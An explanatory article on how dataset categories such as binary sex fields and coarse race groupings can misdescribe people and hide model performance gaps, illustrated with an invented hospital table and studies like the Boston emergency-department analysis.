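# Fair Categories in Dataset Taxonomies: Coarse Groupings and the Binary Sex or Gender Field in Medical Data

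## Datasets, categories and fairness

A dataset about people is usually a table with a row for each person and a column for each property recorded about them. Hospitals, census offices and employers have long kept such tables. Researchers now also use them to train machine-learning models, which are programs that find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones, and to check whether those models work worse for some groups than for others. Both uses depend on earlier decisions about which properties to record and which answers to allow. For example, if a hospital's intake form has only two boxes for sex, the resulting dataset can record only two sexes.

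A small example makes the vocabulary easier to follow. The hospital and its eight patients are invented.

| Patient | Age | Sex | Ethnicity | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | Female | Asian | No diabetes |
| 2 | 71 | Male | White | Diabetes |
| 3 | 58 | Female | Black | Diabetes |
| 4 | 45 | Male | Asian | Diabetes |
| 5 | 23 | Female | White | No diabetes |
| 6 | 29 | Male | Other | No diabetes |
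| 7 | 62 | Female | Asian | Diabetes |
| 8 | 38 | Male | White | No diabetes |

An attribute is a property recorded for each person, such as age, sex, ethnicity or diagnosis. Its categories are the values it may take, such as "Female" or "Asian", and a dataset's taxonomy is its full set of attributes and categories. The curator is the person who designs, collects and maintains the dataset. Some terms vary slightly between papers. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) uses "axis" for an attribute like gender and "group" for a category like women. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations known as STANDING Together, uses "attribute" broadly enough to include blood test results and employment status.

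### One value per person

Almost every taxonomy of this kind gives each person exactly one value for each attribute. Let P be the set of patients and C the set of categories for one attribute. The table assigns each patient p a single category c(p) in C. Patients who share a category form a block. The blocks do not overlap and together contain every patient, so they form a partition of P. The sex column splits the eight patients into {1, 3, 5, 7} and {2, 4, 6, 8}, and the ethnicity column splits them into {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 8}, {3} and {6}. Crossing the two columns gives another partition, with eight possible cells. Six of these are occupied, and four of the six hold one patient each.

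The rule is compulsory for official statistics. The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) require categories to be "mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive". They give sex as the example of a flat classification, a plain list with no levels above or below it, whereas occupations are classified in a hierarchy from broad groups down to detailed ones. The guidelines also describe a classification as a simplification of the real world, and patient 6's ethnicity entry is an example. "Other" makes the column exhaustive, but a reader learns from it only that none of the remaining boxes fit the patient.

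*Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) describes a project that pools records from several hospitals, some of which offer patients a single "multiracial" option while others let them check every race that applies. A form that lets patients tick several boxes still partitions them, because each box works as a yes-or-no attribute and the combinations of ticks form a new, larger partition. The form changes the taxonomy's granularity, which is how finely it divides people. One taxonomy is finer than another if each of its categories fits wholly inside a category of the other. Suppose that the families of patients 1 and 7 come from Bangladesh and that of patient 4 from Korea. A column with "Bangladeshi" and "Korean" would be finer than one with "Asian", and the two new categories would be subgroups of the old one.

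Sex refers to bodily characteristics connected with reproduction, such as chromosomes, gonads and anatomy. It is usually first recorded from a newborn's visible anatomy. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. A transgender person has a gender identity that differs from the sex recorded at birth. A non-binary person has a gender identity that is not simply man or woman. An intersex person has chromosomes, gonads or anatomy that do not all fit the typical male or female pattern. A hospital column headed "Sex" may record any of several facts about a person's body or identity, and the heading seldom makes clear which. Patient 6 in the example is non-binary but had only two boxes to choose from.

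### From the form to the model

Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 curators for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* and divided the life of a dataset into requirements, design, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Curators normally choose the attributes and their categories during design, after they have settled what the data are for and before anyone has collected or labelled a record. A category missing at that point is hard to add later, because somebody would have to go back and ask the people in the dataset.

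Removing or merging categories later is much easier and happens routinely. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), an experiment on telling language models to answer as members of a given demographic group, drops every category with too few annotators to give a stable picture of the group. This removes "Non-binary" from gender and "Hispanic/Latino" from race. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) merges race and ethnicity into one attribute. It gives the number of categories as six but lists only five, and describes them as sufficient for the project although they lack cultural and genetic context. The reasons in both cases are ordinary statistical ones, but the analysis uses a coarser taxonomy than the form did.

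A model can learn a dataset's categories directly or indirectly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes subgroup-aware models, which receive a person's group as an input along with the other measurements, from subgroup-agnostic models, which do not. Knowing the group should improve predictions only if the relationship between the measurements and the disease differs between groups. Even then, a subgroup-aware model can adjust only for differences between the recorded categories. If blood sugar relates to diabetes differently in Bangladeshi and Korean patients, a model that receives "Asian" for both will fit a blend of the two relationships, closer to that of whichever subgroup supplied more rows. A model may still use the attribute when the column is left out, because algorithms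 can infer race without being trained to do so, as Alderman and colleagues point out.

The taxonomy matters again when researchers test the finished model. Suppose that a model trained on many thousands of rows predicts diabetes for the eight patients and flags patients 1, 2, 4 and 7. It has found both men with the disease but only one of the two women, since it missed patient 3, and its single false alarm, patient 1, is also a woman. The true positive rate, meaning the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, is 100% for men and 50% for women. The false positive rate, the share of healthy people whom it flags, is 0% for men and 50% for women. (Nobody should conclude anything from eight patients; the arithmetic is the same for eighty thousand.) Researchers call this comparison a disaggregated evaluation. One widely used standard, equalized odds, demands that both rates be equal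 across groups. In symbols it reads

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y,

where Y is the true diagnosis, Ŷ the model's prediction and A the group: among people with the same true diagnosis, the prediction must be statistically independent of the group.

The formula is the same whatever attribute A represents. Wang objects to the common habit in technical papers of letting A stand for "race or gender" as if the two were interchangeable. The people left out of the usual schemes differ from one attribute to the next. Multiracial people may align with another racial category or stand alone, whereas non-binary people by definition should not be merged into another gender category. The test also compares only the groups listed in A. With the current sex column, patient 6 counts as a healthy man whom the model classified correctly.

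Unequal error rates do not by themselves prove that a model is unfair. Pfohl and colleagues show that when groups differ in how common a disease is, or in how the measurements are distributed, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates for them. If the data come from an unrepresentative selection of patients, the comparison may be invalid unless the researcher can say how the selection worked. Interpreting a disaggregated evaluation therefore requires some account of why the groups differ. This need for care is hardly a reason to record less, since researchers cannot compare groups without recording the category.

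### Where a value comes from

Two tables with the same columns and categories can mean different things because their values may come from different sources. A value may be the person's own answer, an observer's judgement, an entry copied from an administrative record, or an algorithm's inference.

Alderman and colleagues recommend using the person's own answer wherever possible. This is the natural standard for anything that depends on identity. But people can choose only among the options they are given, and they do not always answer for themselves. In the US census, for example, one member of a household fills in the form for everybody. Answers also change. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health*, cite earlier work in which around 6% of answers on race and ethnicity differed between the 2000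 and 2010 censuses. Some of these differences are errors, but others occur because people come to describe themselves differently.

Observers fill in more of the record than patients may realise. Tsalidis and colleagues report research in which hospital clerks decided a patient's race or ethnicity from surname or appearance. This happens partly because staff worry that asking will seem intrusive. In one study, 28% of respondents said they were uncomfortable giving this information to a clerk. The sex recorded at birth is also an observer's judgement, made by whoever attends the delivery.

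An administrative record is a different kind of source because it copies an entry that must have started as an answer, a judgement or an inference, often without recording which. The best-known dispute in algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones. The analysis, and so the debate that followed in hundreds of papers, relied on race classifications from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of the ProPublica authors, when asked, did not know how the county had classified people.

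Ouyang and colleagues linked the primary-care records of 5.86 million US patients to the same patients' entries in Census Bureau data, to compare the recorded race and ethnicity with what people report elsewhere. Race and ethnicity were missing from the health record for 19.3% of patients, and the two sources disagreed for another 8.0%. Disagreement was lowest for White, Black and Asian patients and highest for American Indian and Alaska Native, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. The missing and mismatched entries shifted the estimated rate of diagnosed type 2 diabetes among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders by 24%.

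When gender isn't recorded, researchers often use an algorithm to guess it, usually from a name. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) summarises an earlier survey of 19,924 scholars who had stated their own identities. Even the best tool misclassified 43% of Chinese women, and every tool misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents. More training data would not stop a tool that can return only "female" or "male" from misclassifying non-binary people.

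A single column can also mix these sources. The Danish job site Jobindex used to ask people to choose their gender from a restricted set of options, but stopped asking new job seekers in September 2021 so that recruiters would not take gender into account. To study gender bias in recruiting there, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used about 600,000 pairs of names and self-reported genders to give everyone without an answer the gender most often reported for their first name. Mixing reported and inferred values is not necessarily a fault if the reader knows about it, and STANDING Together asks curators to explain any value that people did not report themselves. However, few curators of health data document their datasets in a standard format. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for published examples and found 176 "datasheets", the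 most common such format, of which 11 described health datasets.

### What an unfair taxonomy does

People may call a set of categories unfair for different reasons. The most direct is that the categories misdescribe someone. Fairness researchers class this as a representational harm, which concerns how a system portrays people, regardless of what they receive from it. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define one such harm, erasure, as presenting a social hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is, in a way that disempowers some group within it. They wrote the definition for the output of language models, but it also fits a form with only two boxes for sex or gender fairly well. Not every simplification is erasure in this sense. Recording age in whole years, for example, is not. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic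 Systems* (2022) lists a related harm, denying people the chance to identify themselves. A clerk who guesses someone's ethnicity from their surname does this even when the guess is right. The bluntest form of misdescription is deleting people from the data. Alderman and colleagues mention datasets from which curators removed patients who did not fit binary gender categories.

A second complaint is that the categories make a model work worse for some people. The blended "Asian" prediction would be an example. The harm here is a missed diagnosis or a needless treatment, and it can affect even patients who never see the form or don't object to its wording.

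The remaining complaint is that the taxonomy hides a failure that may have another cause. In an example from *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023), a lender might compare applicants under 30 with those over 60 and find no disparity, even though applicants aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65. Redrawing the age bands can make the disparity appear or vanish without any change to the model. Wrong values can also hide disparities. When a tool puts people in the wrong groups, each group's average moves towards the averages of the people wrongly placed in it, which tends to shrink real differences. Pipal and colleagues tested this on North Carolina voters, who state their race when they register. Treating each tool's best guess of a voter's race as the truth understated the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration by 36% to 65%, depending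 on the tool.

Overall results can hide differences between groups even when the categories in the data are not at fault. The source data for the blood-pressure model in *A Multidimensional Data-Driven Hybrid Transformer Framework for Non-invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Prediction* (2026) had a column marked M or F. The developers did not give this column to the model, use it to divide the data, or measure performance by sex. They rightly warn that their overall results are not evidence of equal performance for the sexes, but a doctor still doesn't know whether the model works equally well for women.

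A change that resolves one of these complaints may not resolve the others. A "non-binary" box would describe patient 6 correctly, but it would not help a model or a test if only a handful of patients ticked it. A crude category may offend many people without ever changing a prediction. Anyone proposing a better taxonomy therefore has to say which kind of unfairness it is meant to reduce.

Anyone who builds or uses such a table faces three questions. The first is whether the unfairness can be avoided, or whether every list of categories, however long, must leave out or misdescribe somebody. The second is how fine the categories should be, since broad ones hide people and narrow ones leave few patients in each cell. The third is what to do with categories that the curator did not choose. A researcher who receives the hospital's table years later, with two sexes in it, cannot ask patient 6 for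 a better answer, but must still decide whether to use the column, alter it or leave it out.

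## Whether every set of categories erases someone

Zhao and colleagues interviewed curators who were trying to build a fair taxonomy despite what the paper calls "the inherent unfairness of categorization". One curator had drawn up a list of regions that included the United States and Asia, knowing that neither is homogeneous. The phrase combines two claims. The first, that every set of categories leaves something out, is much easier to defend than the second, that leaving it out wrongs somebody.

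### What counts as erasure

A dataset erases an identity when its taxonomy has no place for that identity or merges it into another. Three more familiar faults can look like erasure from outside. The invented hospital can illustrate all four if we add a few mishaps.

| Fault | Example | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | A clerk enters patient 4, who is Asian, as White | Correcting the entry |
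| Under-representation | Patient 3 is the only Black patient | Recruiting more Black patients |
| Missing data | Nobody asked patient 8 about ethnicity | Asking |
| Erasure | Patient 6 is non-binary and the form has two boxes | Changing the list of categories |

The quickest way to tell these faults apart is by how each is fixed. More careful clerks and a thousand extra patients would not help patient 6. The faults can also occur together, as when "Male" is the wrong value for patient 6 but the clerk had no correct value to enter. Under-representation also often leads to erasure, when an analyst merges or drops a small category.

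Many writers use "erasure" more broadly. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), which compares definitions in research on language-processing software, quotes one that covers any lack of adequate representation of a group's members, intended or not. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* likewise includes groups that are systematically under-represented. A broad definition suits a program that writes text, since it has no list of categories to inspect, but for a table it makes it unclear what needs to be fixed.

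Two recent papers define erasure in nearly opposite ways. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) reserves "erasure" for giving a group the symbols of another, usually dominant, group, and treats a group's complete absence as a separate kind of omission. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026), a scheme "erases" genders when it lists only "man" and "woman", and "homogenizes" genderqueer, non-binary and gender non-conforming people when it lumps them together. The definition used for the table covers both.

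A set of categories can erase someone in three ways. The simplest is to have no category for them. An "Other" box helps less than it seems to. In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) points out that a tick beside "none of the above" may stand for something shameful, stigmatised or undiscovered, and the table will not show which. The official classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand had 77 "not elsewhere classified" categories for jobs held by too few people to have their own category, a rule that Star observes would include the prime minister.

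In the second form of erasure, a broad category absorbs narrower ones, as "Asian" absorbed "Bangladeshi" and "Korean" in the hospital's table. In the third, somebody changes a person's answer to fit the categories. Suppose patient 6 crosses out both boxes and writes "non-binary" in the margin, but the clerk types "Male" because the software accepts only "Male" or "Female". The patient's answer is then lost from the data. This form is the hardest to detect because the finished table looks complete. Corvi and colleagues similarly note that erasure in language is hard to identify because it often consists of something being absent.

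### The argument and its first premise

Spelled out, the case for inherent unfairness runs like this:

1. People differ in more ways than any finite list of categories can hold.
2. A taxonomy must place each person in one of its categories or drop the person.
3. Some of these people lose a distinction that matters to them.
4. That loss is unfair to them.
5. So every taxonomy is unfair to someone.

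The classic source for the early steps of the argument is Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classifications ranging from causes of death to race under apartheid. They say an ideal classification applies consistent principles, has mutually exclusive categories, and covers everything in its domain. The UN guidelines for official statistics require the last two properties. Bowker and Star had found no working system that met all three requirements and doubted that any could. The International Classification of Diseases, for example, sorts by at least four overlapping principles and leaves out diseases too rare to matter statistically. They add that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they call dangerous but explicitly not bad in itself. They accept something close to the first three premises but decline to draw the general conclusion.

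The premise that no finite list can hold all the differences between people should be limited to lists short enough to use, for which it is plainly true. It is doubtful as a claim about every finite list. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions allow 2³³ combinations of answers, about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of people alive, so in principle everybody could have their own category. But nobody could compare groups of one, so the result would hardly be a set of categories.

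The philosopher Ian Hacking gives another reason why a list may fall short. He argues in *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books, that classifying people changes them, and that the changes then force a revision of the classification. He calls this the looping effect. His main example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. The first patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, because patients developed the symptoms their doctors expected, then stranger ones, which the doctors added to the standard description. After psychiatrists renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder, they stopped expecting patients to have several distinct personalities, and patients stopped presenting them.

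Hacking thinks it absurd to say that nobody in 1950 had the traits now called high-functioning autism. But he argues that it was not yet a way to be a person, in that people did not understand themselves, or deal with their families and employers, under that description. If he is right, even a list of categories that fitted everyone when it was published could fail later, because it cannot include an identity that nobody yet has.

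Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, accepts that classifications affect people but denies that this must make the classifications unstable. A diagnosis of depression will change how a patient feels and behaves, but depression needs a new definition only if many patients change in the same direction, and by enough that the old criteria no longer fit. This need not happen when a category follows a biological property. Down syndrome, for example, is defined by an extra twenty-first chromosome, which awareness of the diagnosis does not change. Tsou reads Hacking as making a claim about all human classifications. The two hardly disagree if Hacking's claim was more modest, a reading that Tsou concedes in a footnote is possible.

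Categories of race and gender identity have little of that basis in biology. Hanna and colleagues trace how the US census once counted "quadroons" and "octoroons", how a federal directive of 1977 fixed five groups for government use, and how a 1997 revision separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and turned "Hispanic" from a race into an ethnicity. Political pressure explains much of this history, perhaps more than looping does. Whatever the cause, no version of the list was final, so there is no reason to expect an ethnicity column to stay adequate for a century, as a blood-group column may.

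### Free text and several answers

The second premise, that a taxonomy must place people or drop them, assumes a closed list, but a form could instead leave a blank space. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026), an audit of voice recordings collected for research, reports that when one dataset, PTMV, let speakers describe themselves, some combined trans, non-binary and masculine identities in a single answer. A menu that made them choose among those words would have misdescribed them and might have discouraged some from taking part. According to the audit, strict gender categories also aren't necessary for describing voices, because voices vary so much among speakers and across gender identities.

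Even when a survey lets people write in their gender, someone must group the answers to count them. *Counting the Countless*, an essay in the magazine Real Life by Os Keyes, a researcher on gender and data, describes a well-meaning survey with an open box for gender. To see how the answers are distributed, or how they relate to anything else, the analyst must decide whether "bigender" and "nonbinary" belong together, whether to count trans women with women, and which answers mean "trans woman". The analyst therefore sorts participants into categories without asking them, even though they answered in their own words.

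Using software to analyse free-text answers does not entirely remove the need for fixed categories. *In your own words* (2026), a project designed to get beyond fixed options, asked people to describe their race, gender or sexual orientation in at least two or three sentences, and used a computational method to find themes in the answers. But the researchers relied on a survey platform's categories to recruit participants. They could not set quotas for transgender status and gender identity at the same time, so they drew two samples of 150 people. Half of one sample was transgender, and 80% of the other was non-binary. The survey also had multiple-choice identity questions, and the researchers used those categories throughout the analysis.

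Still, an open answer keeps information that is lost as soon as someone ticks the wrong box. With the patient's own words on record, one researcher can group "bigender" with "nonbinary" and another can separate them. A doctor can also read the answer without grouping it. So the second premise holds for every statistical analysis but not for every record. Letting people tick several boxes has a similar effect, within the limits of the boxes supplied.

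### When a lost distinction is a wrong

Blood groups are the standard counterexample to the idea that lost information always matters to somebody. A column with the values A, B, AB and O merges people whose red cells differ in many other ways, but hardly anyone feels misdescribed by it. Bowker and Star report that the 1948 edition of the International Classification of Diseases divided deaths caused by animals into those caused by venomous and non-venomous animals, and gave only dogs and rats their own categories. A farmer killed by a bull was counted in a residual category, but it would be odd to say that the statisticians had wronged him.

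These examples show that some taxonomies lose information without being unfair to anyone, which is enough to refute the conclusion as it stands. But the loss can still be harmful. A transfusion laboratory that knew only the letter of a patient's blood group, and not the rhesus factor, could kill the patient. That harm would come from lacking a fact needed for treatment and would have nothing to do with the patient's sense of self.

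The early history of AIDS combines the two kinds of loss. Doctors first saw the disease mainly in gay men, and an early name for it was "gay-related immune deficiency". Star recounts how health workers and people infected through transfusions remained puzzling cases for years because they did not fit the category. Most public health officials also took years to recognise that bisexual men were passing the infection to wives and girlfriends. The category stigmatised gay men and failed to protect the people it left out, most of whom would not have wanted the label.

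The fourth premise therefore needs an account of who is owed recognition, and for what purpose. One answer from political philosophy, given in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, is that absorbing a group into a dominant one takes away its power to define itself. On this view the wrong doesn't depend on any later decision, so patient 6 has a complaint even if "Male" never changes a diagnosis. Corvi and colleagues would limit such complaints to distinctions within a harmful social hierarchy. Their example of an erasing statement is a denial that bisexuality is real. People who have always ranked below others have reason to object when a form leaves them out, but people with an unusual red-cell antigen usually don't.

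A person's own description is not always the one a study needs. Hanna and colleagues, following the sociologist Wendy Roth, separate race into several dimensions. Racial identity is how people describe themselves without preset options, and racial self-classification is the box they tick. Observed race is what others take them to be, reflected race is what they believe others take them to be, and phenotype covers features such as skin colour and hair. These dimensions can differ for the same person. Identity is useful for studying voting or social networks, while observed race is useful for studying racial profiling. If a man calls himself multiracial but police officers see him as Black, a study of police stops that used only his own description could miss the discrimination he meets.

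That study would not wrong him by recording "Black" if the column were labelled as the officers' impression, but it would if the researchers presented that impression as his identity. A defensible fourth premise might therefore be that losing a distinction is unfair when somebody could reasonably have kept it and either uses the category for a purpose to which the distinction matters or presents the category as a statement of who the person is. The first condition matters because a curator can't be blamed for failing to build a list with no gaps, only for choosing one gap over another, which is roughly what Bowker and Star mean when they call a category an ethical choice.

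### Being counted and staying out

Shared categories have drawbacks, but they are also how people show that they are treated worse than others. Catherine D'Ignazio, who wrote *Data Feminism* with Lauren Klein, told News Is Out (2024) that anyone trying to persuade people who control resources needs data, and summed up the point as "What's counted counts." Hacking makes a similar case for bureaucracy, which many of his readers distrust. Schools in prosperous countries use categories of developmental problems to find children who need help and assign them to services.

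Hanna and colleagues defend racial categories on these grounds, despite what they say about the history of such categories. They consider a proposal by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes to let an algorithm find "race-like" groups, for instance from patterns of residential segregation, so that designers of fair models need not reproduce official racial categories. Hanna and colleagues reject the proposal because employers, police and landlords act on race, even though society invented it. We might also learn little about courts or schools from a measure built around segregated housing, and people would still see the new groups as races.

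Categories can also bring people together. Star compares an adolescent who had Kaposi's sarcoma in 1979, before the cancer was recognised as a common sign of AIDS, to a person who is "Other" along with twenty million more. The adolescent is isolated, while the other person may have the beginnings of a social movement. Hacking notes that gay men and women took over a classification that doctors and courts had used against them. They could hardly have done so if each person had insisted on a separate category.

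The 1997 revision of US racial statistics shows how these interests conflict. People who identified as multiracial marched on Washington with their families over the category, and the government's new rules allowed everyone to choose more than one race. According to Bowker and Star, many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups vigorously opposed the option as a "whitewash" in which distinctions important for policy would disappear. If people who had been counted as Black moved into a new group, the counts used to support claims of discrimination might shrink. This case is the best evidence here for the view that no list satisfies everyone, and it is also evidence against the assumption that a finer list is automatically fairer.

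Some people would rather not appear on any list. Amelia Dogan, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told News Is Out that LGBTQ+ people who prove their existence still don't get the resources they need. The announcement for Data & Society's *Data in Visibility*, a discussion between Nikita Shepard and Harris Kornstein, describes refusal as "a kind of strategic invisibility", motivated partly by surveillance and data breaches. Keyes goes further and argues against reform altogether, because additional gender options on identity documents help those who can afford new documents and can risk the state's attention, while confirming the state's authority to decide gender. When critics showed that face-recognition software worked badly on dark-skinned women, the suggested remedy was more diverse data. Keyes objects that better recognition mainly helps the police track people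 they already single out.

In the numbered argument, the unfairness lay in having no box, but for Keyes a well-designed box may make matters worse. Keyes's objection seems strongest where the people collecting the data have power over those they describe and little wish to help them. It is weaker in a clinic, where a patient may need the doctor to know something and will bear the consequences if the doctor doesn't. Still, it shows that absence from a dataset does not always harm a person. Guessing a category for someone who has chosen to stay out would wrong them.

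### Changing and overlapping identities

Even a long list of categories may not work for a person whose identity changes over time. Suppose that patient 5, recorded as female at 23, tells the hospital at 30 that he is a man, and that the form has the category he wants. In the previous section's notation, the table assumed one value c(p) for each patient, but he needs one for each date, c(p, t). If the hospital overwrites the old entry, later readers can't tell which value applied when a doctor interpreted his earlier results, but if it keeps only the old entry, the record misdescribes him now. Storing both values with their dates solves these problems but reveals to everyone who opens the file that he is transgender. Keyes describes the same problem after a name change, when every system that recorded the change keeps evidence of it.

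No format suits both the patient who wants a continuous history and the one who wants earlier entries closed. Bowker and Star suggest asking whether a label is reversible and who controls it, which seems more useful here than asking how many categories the form has. A hospital could keep the dated history and let the patient decide who sees it, although someone reading the patient's old blood tests might need to see it.

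Hanna and colleagues cite studies in which people's racial self-identification changed in response to their arrest records and class position. An analyst who replaced every earlier answer with the latest one, meaning to respect people's current identity, could then distort the relation between race and arrest, because the arrest had helped to produce the answer. Keeping dated answers allows the analyst to see this, but each answer still describes only one moment, and a record updated once a year will not track a sense of gender that shifts from week to week. *Queer Data* (Guyan, 2022) describes a tension in data about queer people, in which categories fix one idea of what an identity means and institutions then use that fixed idea to make decisions.

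The other hard case is a person who belongs to several categories of the same attribute. A patient who is both Black and Asian, for example, needs two values in one column. If the form accepts only one, the other is lost. If the hospital creates a "multiracial" category, it groups this patient with people who are White and American Indian, who may not share the patient's experiences or medical risks. Categories of different attributes are simpler to record because a table can hold "Black", "Jewish" and "female" in separate columns, though those columns don't capture what it is like to be all three.

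If patients can tick every box that applies, the dataset keeps their whole answer, but the analyst must choose how to count it. Five boxes allow 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations with at least one tick. Treating each combination as a group preserves every distinction but leaves many groups nearly empty. The analyst can instead count a patient who ticks both Black and Asian once in each group. That would meet some of the civil rights groups' concern, because nobody would leave the Black total by ticking a second box. But the groups would overlap, their shares would add up to more than 100%, and a comparison of Black with Asian patients would include the same person on both sides. The overlap is harmless in a count of how many people face anti-Black discrimination, but it is an error in a statistical test that assumes separate groups, so the analyst has to handle it explicitly there. A dataset that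 keeps the original ticks can support both kinds of count.

### Some loss, unequal unfairness

Any taxonomy that is short enough to use and covers attributes people care about will still lose some distinction that somebody values, which is a weaker claim than saying that every set of categories erases someone. This doesn't apply to the blood-group column, because almost nobody cares about the distinctions it loses. Free text postpones the loss until the analysis, and recording dates or allowing multiple answers reduces it.

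Even if every taxonomy causes some unfair losses, one could cause a hundred times more than another. It therefore doesn't follow that all taxonomies are equally unfair, or that a curator may as well use whichever is to hand.

Sets of categories can seldom be compared with a single number, because their losses fall on different people. There may be no neutral way to weigh a multiracial person's wish for an accurate description against a civil rights group's need for a solid count. Some pairs are still easy to rank. In 1960 the US census stopped relying on interviewers to identify people's race and asked people themselves. The list was finite and still misdescribed many of those who answered, but they no longer had to accept a stranger's judgement of their appearance. South Africa's apartheid government also used a finite list of races, but it assigned people to them by law, and those who thought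 the assignment wrong had to lodge an objection.

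## What coarse categories hide

Researchers can measure some of the losses that a taxonomy causes. For example, they can measure whether a model makes more mistakes for Bangladeshi patients than for Korean patients, whatever either group thinks of the label "Asian". Merging the two groups into one category can hide that difference, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

### How an average loses a subgroup

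Suppose that 1,000 patients in one category have a disease, 900 from one subgroup and 100 from another. A test detects 90% of the cases in the larger subgroup (810 patients) and 50% of those in the smaller one (50 patients). The detection rate for the merged category is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%.

In general, if the subgroups make up shares w₁ and w₂ of the cases and have detection rates s₁ and s₂, the merged rate is

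s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂.

The merged rate differs from s₁ by w₂ times the gap between the subgroups, and from s₂ by w₁ times that gap, so each subgroup's distance from the merged rate depends on the other's size. Here, a doctor who assumed a rate of 86% for everybody would be off by 4 points for the nine patients in ten who belong to the larger subgroup, and by 36 points for the rest. The smaller subgroup has a tenth of the cases but more than a third of the missed ones, 50 out of 140.

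Even someone who knows the sizes of the subgroups cannot calculate their separate rates from the average. The smaller subgroup could contribute anywhere from 0 to 100 detected cases, so its rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the larger subgroup's rate could be anything from 84.4% to 95.6%. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) calculates bounds of this kind for diabetes among 25,500 Asian adults in a US health survey, whose merged rate was 8.98%. If a subgroup formed a fifth of such a sample, we could tell from the merged rate alone only that its diabetes rate was between zero and about 45%. Narrower bounds require an outside assumption, such as that the rate in every Asian subgroup lies between the lowest and highest rates found in other ethnic groups.

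A subgroup's weight in an average depends on how many of its members enter the calculation. A detection rate counts only people with the disease, so it can also hide poor results for a subgroup that is large in the population but seldom has the disease. The average can also improve while the test gets worse for the smaller subgroup. If a new version of the test detects 95% of cases in the larger subgroup and only 10% in the smaller one, the merged rate rises to 86.5%.

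Now suppose that White patients, the comparison group, also have a detection rate of 86%. A fairness check with two categories finds no gap at all, while a check with three finds a gap of 40 points. Because a merged rate always lies between the rates of its subgroups, splitting a category can widen the largest gap in a dataset or leave it as it was, but cannot narrow it. (In small samples, some of the widening will be chance.)

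### Emergency patients in Boston

In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) measured how much coarse race categories hide in real medical data. They studied about 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to the emergency department of one Boston hospital. Patients could describe themselves broadly, as "Asian", or more specifically, as "Asian - Chinese". This gave four coarse groups and 26 finer ones, including four for patients who chose only the broad label.

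The study tested five risk scores. Two were established clinical rules, which calculate a patient's risk from age and vital signs such as heart rate. The other three were models trained on the hospital's own data. Each used 64 inputs to predict one of three outcomes: admission to hospital, a critical outcome (death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours), or a return to the emergency department within 72 hours. Movva and colleagues trained each model on 30% of the data and tested it on the remaining 70%, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. They used most of the data for testing because the models needed little training data to reach their best performance, while measuring performance in small groups required many test cases.

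The researchers measured the trained models' performance in four ways: the false positive rate, the false negative rate and two summaries of how well a score separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. For every outcome, every measure and every coarse group, performance on at least one finer group differed significantly from performance on its coarse group. The researchers then compared the standard deviation of performance across the four coarse groups with the average standard deviation across the finer groups inside each. In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance varied more within coarse groups than between them, sometimes more than twice as much. Noisier estimates from small groups could have created this result artificially, but it remained when the researchers shrank the coarse groups to the average size of the finer ones.

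Brazilian patients, for example, made up only 820 of the roughly 126,000 patients classed as White, well under 1%, so their results could hardly affect the White average. By one of the summary measures, the models performed significantly worse for them than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. For admissions, the model underestimated their risk and so missed more of the Brazilian patients whom doctors went on to admit.

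For admissions and critical outcomes, Movva and colleagues found no significant correlation between a group's size and any of the four performance measures. Salvadoran patients, another small group, got better admission predictions than Hispanic patients overall. A small group's results have little effect on an average, whether the model works well or badly for that group.

The finer groups differed in three ways that help explain the results. First, outcomes were more common in some groups than in others. Second, certain illnesses were also more common in some groups. Hypothyroidism, for example, was nearly three times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients. Third, the same measurements could indicate different risks in different groups. Nurses gave each arriving patient an urgency score from 1 to 5, and in three of the four coarse groups the relation between that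 score and critical outcomes varied among the finer groups. A model that fits one relation for everybody then produces the kind of blend described earlier for Bangladeshi and Korean patients.

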